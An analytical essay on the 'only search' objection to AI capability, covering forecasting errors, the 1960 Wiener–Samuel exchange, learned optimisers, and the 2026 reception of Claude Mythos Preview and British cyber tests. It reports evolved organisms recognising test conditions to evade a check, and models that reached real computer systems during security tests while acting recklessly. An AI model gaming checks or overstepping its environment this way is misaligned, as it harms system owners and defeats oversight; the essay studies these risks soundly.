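Todd gives three reasons for his own errors. One is that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Another is that he misread test scores. On the kind of curve that progress was following, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. After a rise from 2% to 4%, adding two points each time gives a forecast of 10% after three more steps, while doubling gives 32%.

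His third reason is closer to the objection. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having "genuinely novel insights", and he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. This is a ceiling claim about novelty. Many people who say "only search" have the same gap in mind, but others may doubt that AI can produce new ideas for reasons unrelated to search.

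The expert panel's members explained their forecasts in writing, producing 1.7 million words. Researchers could count how often people with low forecasts mentioned search, and check whether those who did were further off than people who were equally cautious for other reasons. This would not prove that the objection lowered anyone's estimate, since people can settle on a number first and look for reasons afterwards, but it would be much better evidence than the forecasts alone.

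### Two people who changed their minds

Mathematics is prominent in a few forecasters' explanations of why they revised their views. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that a year earlier he had doubted whether language models were the right tool for forecasting, because they didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He wrote in August that this was "clearly no longer the case", now that they could solve important open problems in mathematics.

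The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revised his forecast by more. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was "a really important update" for him, but he also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up research at the companies that build it.

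Patel describes AI's work in mathematics as "search-and-match discovery", so he accepts something close to the mechanism claim. He also grants that progress has favoured problems whose answers are easy to check, and that there is little sign of AI asking deep new questions or founding new fields. He sees these limits as a reason to take the results more seriously, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities it seems to lack.

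He then argues that the worth claim matters less for AI research than for mathematics, because AI companies mainly want methods that improve their models, whether or not anyone can explain why the methods work. A persistent system that is good at connecting ideas from different fields could therefore be very valuable to them, even if it never has a deep idea.

The comparison is weak when it comes to checking results. Checking a proof in Lean takes little computing power, but finding out whether a new training method works on a large model can take a great deal. When it does, a search that depends on many failed attempts is much less attractive. Small experiments can stand in for large ones only if their results carry over.

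Patel's earlier caution also had a different source from the "only search" objection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are therefore less productive at real jobs. He still thinks ordinary jobs are harder to automate than people assume when they look at a model like GPT-6.

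Other well-informed people have seen the same mathematical results and expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%.

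## How warnings about AI capabilities were received

People who expect little of a machine seldom give their reasons in forecasts, but they sometimes do when replying to a public warning about it. An early example is a 1960 exchange in the journal *Science* between the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a checkers program that learned from experience.

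### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine "which has not been put into it". People took this to mean that a machine must always stay under its makers' control. Wiener thought a machine could escape that control without being cleverer than its makers.

Wiener's main example was IBM's work on checkers. The simplest game program relies on a fixed scoring function, like the one Shannon proposed for chess. A learning program reviews its past games and adjusts the weight of each factor in the score to fit its wins better than its losses. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, a checkers program could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors, but not the final weights or the moves they led to, and Wiener counted the result as originality.

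He thought such a machine was dangerous if it was also fast and had a badly stated goal. It could finish its task long before anyone understood how it was doing it, so criticism could come too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points and destroy the country it was defending, if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted. People had to be sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really desired, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

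Wiener overestimated the machines in one respect. He wrote that chess programs could "most certainly play a respectable amateur game", but five months later Newell and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old novice.

Samuel replied that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and produces only what people have put into it, apart from rare malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He adds that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that people are as mechanical as machines.

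The claim that nothing comes out except what went in is true of any program that doesn't use chance, in the sense that the program and its data determine every move, but it is false if it means that the programmer foresaw what would come out. Samuel's own program was a counterexample. By 1964 it consistently beat him, according to the *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). Samuel attributed this to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it make in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He was giving an early version of "only search", but he was also conceding much of Wiener's argument, since a programmer who needs years to check an analysis can't do so before the machine acts on it.

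Wiener's argument did not require the machine to have a will either. His bottle factory has none, and it causes trouble by pursuing a subsidiary aim, making yet more bottles, that follows correctly from the aim its owner specified. Samuel's choice between believing in magic and believing that people are mechanical would not have troubled Newell and Simon, who, according to Burck, held that people are no more or less determinate than computers.

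Samuel added that people must be smarter than a machine to make it appear smarter than they are. This claim is hard to reconcile with AlphaZero. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess and a method of learning, and top grandmasters later picked up new ideas from it.

Samuel combined the view that "nothing new comes out" with high expectations of computers and little worry about them. In 1964 he thought that businessmen might be discussing their problems with computers in twenty years or so, and that programs would instruct machines to design more powerful ones. But he dismissed the risk. He guessed that people were about as likely to build a brainlike machine that acted independently as every American was to have a coronary on the same night. Burck adds an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost over $1 quintillion, though the article's own figures give about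 $10 billion.

In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". This was reasonable given the record up to then, since learning machines had caused no catastrophe and Wiener had given no date by which they would. Samuel also pointed out that Wiener had been relaxed about computers in 1952, partly because he thought they would always be severely limited compared with the brain. Wiener had evidently changed his mind by 1960. But he was right that a machine can do things its makers neither foresaw nor could check in time, as the checkers program had already shown.

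### Search as a safety concern

Samuel found it reassuring that machines have no will. Many AI safety researchers start from a similar description but find it worrying, because a strong search for whatever scores highest can find high-scoring answers that nobody wanted, even without understanding them.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined this concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that looks ahead is an optimiser, but a bottle cap is not, even though people designed it well for holding water in.

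The main worry was about optimisers that nobody had intended to build. Training a network is a search through possible settings of its parameters, and it might produce a network that itself searches, for an objective that only resembles the intended one. Suppose designers reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in training has a green door. The program may learn to look for green doors instead of exits. If the green door in a new maze leads to a cupboard, the program would then go to the cupboard, and improving its search would only get it there faster.

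The definition is hard to meet. Researchers found look-ahead inside Leela's chess network that comes close, but they did not show that the network represents an explicit objective. A system could also do harm without searching, so the argument covers only one of several sources of danger.

A program that tries more candidates is more likely to find one that exploits a mistake in the scoring rule, even when the search method stays the same. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits such a mistake and gets the top score. A program that tries ten candidates has a 0.1% chance of finding one. With 10,000 tries the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.9%. If the program finds such a candidate, it chooses it because it scores best.

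Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, by keeping the best scorers and varying them, have met many such mistakes. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected their stories in 2018 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for speed, expecting them to walk, but some grew tall and fell over instead. Another system, meant to repair a faulty sorting program, made the program return an empty list, which counted as sorted. To stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction, Charles Ofria tested mutants separately and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test conditions and not reproduce under them, but kept reproducing as before outside the test.

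People remember such stories because they are surprising, so the collection can't show how often this happens. Samuel could also have replied, correctly, that a person had written the faulty rule in each case. But that person had not known what the rule would produce, which was what worried Wiener.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta unexpectedly got into real computer systems during security tests, as Martin (2026) recounts in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Anthropic examined four incidents involving its own models and found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The testers had set goals that were safe only inside a simulation, and a configuration mistake had connected the simulation to the internet. Most of the models used basic methods, so a critic could truthfully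 say that they did nothing technically new, but that would not have reassured the owners of the systems.

### The reception of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. Instead, it gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The company reported that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, one of them 27 years old. The model had also produced 181 usable attacks from flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, whereas Anthropic's previous best model had produced two.

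In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier broadly approved of the restricted release of Claude Mythos. He described it as in many respects the responsible disclosure that researchers had long urged, though he had reservations. The developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in a piece headlined *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

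Others thought the alarm was overdone. When the columnist Thomas Friedman paused his writing about a war to announce a "stunning advance", the computer scientist Cal Newport responded with a sceptical essay, *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* The news site Tom's Hardware went further in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, objecting that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews and that a much-publicised 16-year-old flaw was not critical by Anthropic's own account. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised a commentator for repeating Anthropic's figures with almost no analysis of his own.

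These are objections to the evidence, and some are good. A sample of 198 is less of a problem than it sounds, because a random sample of that size would estimate the share of genuine flaws to within about seven percentage points. It matters more whether the reviewers picked the sample at random. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, includes another argument. Some sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. That counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it doesn't show that either model was weak, since both could be a large advance on earlier models.

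None of these objections depends on how the model found the flaws. Drew Breunig, who emphasised search most clearly, took the results seriously and treated something close to the mechanism claim as a reason for concern. He noticed that in official British tests the model did better the more computing the testers paid for. If that continued, he argued in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, defenders would have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers would spend on exploiting them.

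### What the British tests measured

The tests came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. Its April report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, described "continued improvement" on separate security puzzles but "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. One of the tests, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take human experts about 20 hours.

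As with the 100-step proof, ordinary progress on single steps can suddenly change how often the whole attack succeeds. A model that cannot recover from a mistake completes 32 steps in 3% of attempts if it gets each step right 90% of the time, and in 72% if it gets each right 99% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and models can often try again, but the test results have a similar pattern. The Decoder, a news site about AI, gives the April figures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares two OpenAI models on single tasks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's later test of the same two models on a much harder network, Zero Energy.

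| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps completed out of 32 | 16 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 22 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| The Last Ones, complete takeovers | None | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Single tasks, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Single tasks, simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks, avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
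| Zero Energy, complete takeovers | None | All 11 completed runs |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at Zero Energy, where its predecessor had always failed. Someone who looked only at the single tasks could still reasonably have seen little new in the model.

AISI had built Zero Energy with stronger security and no deliberate way in. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a trade news report, GPT-6.2 Astra also solved it in all twelve of its runs, at a median cost of $168. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. Proposing and testing hypotheses is search, which is consistent with AISI also calling the work original security research.

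The test had limits. No security team was watching the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

AISI itself was slow to see how fast AI capabilities were growing, although its job was to measure them. It had estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Those rates imply growth by a factor of 2.8 or 5.9 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun. It also spent five months building a test called Zero Energy, which it expected to hold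 "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI took these systems very seriously and still underestimated them, so underestimating AI is poor evidence that someone believed machines only search.

### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

In the same months, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was telling organisations that the attacks were familiar. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said on 3 November that the threat was rising "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because weaknesses that people had tolerated for too long were now easy to find on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). On 24 November the agency announced a marked rise since September in attacks that used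 AI, and said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers' tools were faster, cheaper and more exhaustive in their searches than people working without them, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

This is sound advice about which defences to use. If attackers exploit the same weaknesses as before, the same precautions stop them, and the NCSC said that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. An organisation that believed AI had made those precautions useless might waste money on exotic products or give up. The attacks have also been noisy and easy to detect so far.

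"Nothing new" is much worse as advice about how quickly to act. The table shows the chance that an attack comes before the repair, assuming the chance of an attack is the same each day after the flaw becomes public.

| Average time until an attack | Repair after 7 days | Repair after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 11% | 0.8% |
| 2 days | 97% | 22% |

The repair is the same in every case. An organisation that takes a week to make it was fairly safe from slower attackers but is almost never safe from faster ones. The numbers are invented, but the NCSC's advice also shifted towards faster repair. On 1 December, the day AISI published its results, the NCSC urged organisations to repair internet-facing systems within hours rather than days.

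Cost can also change who is at risk. At $100 an hour, 20 hours of expert work costs $2,000, so a thief who expects to make $1,000 from a small business will leave it alone. At $168 the same attack makes a profit. The small business faces a familiar kind of attack, but it used to be safe because it wasn't worth the trouble. (The $168 comes from a test with no defenders, so a real attack might cost more.)

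The NCSC's blog post of 1 December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), had a very different title from its earlier message, but the two are compatible. In November the agency described attacks that criminals were carrying out with cheap, widely available models, and in December it described what the best models could do in a test. It expected similar abilities to reach openly available models during 2027, and said that any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It also warned against treating the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

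The absence of attacks was also a poor guide. In September, and again at the start of November, Martin reported that officials had seen no rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had been increasing since September. The two statements may refer to different kinds of attack, but victims also take time to notice a break-in, and agencies take time to count the reports.

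### Other reasons for discounting a warning

Some reasons for doubting these warnings had nothing to do with search. For example, Anthropic sells AI models, and announcing that its latest is too powerful to release is good publicity. Commercial interests can also favour reassurance. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline in which "IBM experts" promised that electronic brains were no threat. Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers. A commercial motive is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show whether a claim is true.

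Earlier false alarms also make people cautious about new ones. Tutorials Dojo, a training site, reports that sceptics compared Mythos with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full nine months later, without the harm that some had expected. Freethink likewise treats Wiener as someone whose predictions did not come true.

It is rational to give less weight to a source that often raises false alarms. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is as dangerous as its maker claims. If the maker would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 50% of the time when it wasn't, the warning raises the chance to only 17%. If an outside body then runs a test that 80% of dangerous models pass and 5% of harmless ones do, a pass raises the chance from 17% to 76%. AISI's April results gave the public independent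 evidence of this kind about Mythos within a week of the announcement, though the tests did not cover the claim about thousands of flaws. After that, suspicion of Anthropic's motives was a much weaker reason for dismissing the model.

Some warnings were also too vague to act on. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would fundamentally transform cyber attack and defence within months. In September, Martin noted that it was still unclear how. Such a warning is hard to check, as is a claim about AI's limits that names no task. OpenAI did better by publishing a threshold for a "Critical" rating that includes capabilities people can check. One way for a model to meet it is to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

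### How to tell whether the objection caused delay

The best evidence that the "only search" objection slowed anyone down would be a dated record showing that someone with the power to act received a specific warning and put off a decision because the machine was only searching, or only doing familiar things faster. A sceptical quotation and a later disaster would not be enough. Even with a dated record, a historian would also need to show that similar organisations with the same information and budget, but without that belief, acted sooner.

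Neither the 1960 exchange nor the reception of Mythos meets this standard. No known decision depended on the exchange, and the critics of Mythos named above objected mainly to the evidence and to Anthropic's motives. Many organisations had also left weaknesses unrepaired for years before AI could find them, as Horne complained. Repairs cost money and interrupt work, so a slow response in 2026 may have had the same causes as one in 2016.

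An agency that sends out security alerts could test whether the objection makes organisations complacent by randomly sending subscribers one of two versions of the same alert. Both would give the same facts and instructions, but one would begin by saying that the attacks use no new methods. The agency could measure how long each organisation took to make the repair. If the objection does make organisations complacent, those that received that version should take longer. They might equally act sooner, because a familiar problem seems easier to deal with. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, after all, people who watched an explanation of how language models work became more confident about using them.
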